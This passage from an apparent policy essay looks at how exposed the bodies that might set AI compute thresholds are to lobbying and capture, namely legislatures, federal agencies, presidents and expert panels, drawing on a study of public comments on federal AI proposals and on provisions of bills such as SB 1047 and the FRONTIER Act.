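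Polls can measure those underlying values. A pollster could ask whether a company should have to wait for outside approval before releasing a model that might help cause 50 deaths, or how long a delay people would accept for an extra safety test. The answers would be more useful for judging the bans in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act than for judging their compute thresholds. Respondents give up nothing whichever answer they choose, so a legislature should treat large majorities as permission to act but disregard small differences.

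### Whether other bodies are better protected

If legislatures are open to lobbying, that is an argument for letting an agency set thresholds. American agencies must usually publish a proposed rule, invite written comments and consider them before deciding, so attempts at influence at least leave a public record. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. It found little sign in the comments that companies gained an advantage by submitting large volumes of technical information, as earlier research had warned they could. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources.

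That is reassuring about one channel, but it does not show that officials weighed the evidence fairly. Earlier work that Tran and colleagues review found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. Another study they cite found that, across 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may often discuss a comment mainly to protect the rule in court. Tran and colleagues also excluded 10,452 of their 13,698 comments because they had less than two pages of text. Individuals wrote about 80 per cent of the excluded comments. The organisations that write long comments are largely the same ones that lobby legislatures.

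*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central AI regulator could fall under the influence of AI companies without anyone acting corruptly. It adds that schools, doctors, lawyers and media companies would also have reasons to influence the regulator, because AI may threaten their incomes. An agency could therefore set a threshold too low as well as too high. The same objection applies to legislatures, where these groups have well-established lobbies.

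Heads of government are probably more exposed than either, because a lobbyist has only one person to persuade. Presidents can also change an order without publishing a draft. Trump's 2026 order cut officials' access to new models from 90 days in the draft to 30, and there was no docket to check for the reason. Campaign Legal Center reports that AI companies were among the many businesses that gave millions of dollars to celebrate his inauguration.

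Members of expert panels don't need campaign money, but they may depend on the industry for research funding, data or future jobs. Many of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about academic capture for this reason. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding and more technical expertise inside government and civil society. Publishing a panel's draft for comment, as California's working group did, also helps. Legislators could then compare a lobbyist's claims about compute with an assessment the lobbyist's employer did not fund.

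The limits on a body's power also affect who will lobby it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Companies just above the threshold would have a strong reason to ask for an increase. Safety groups could only ask the official not to raise it, and would have to go to Congress to get it lowered.
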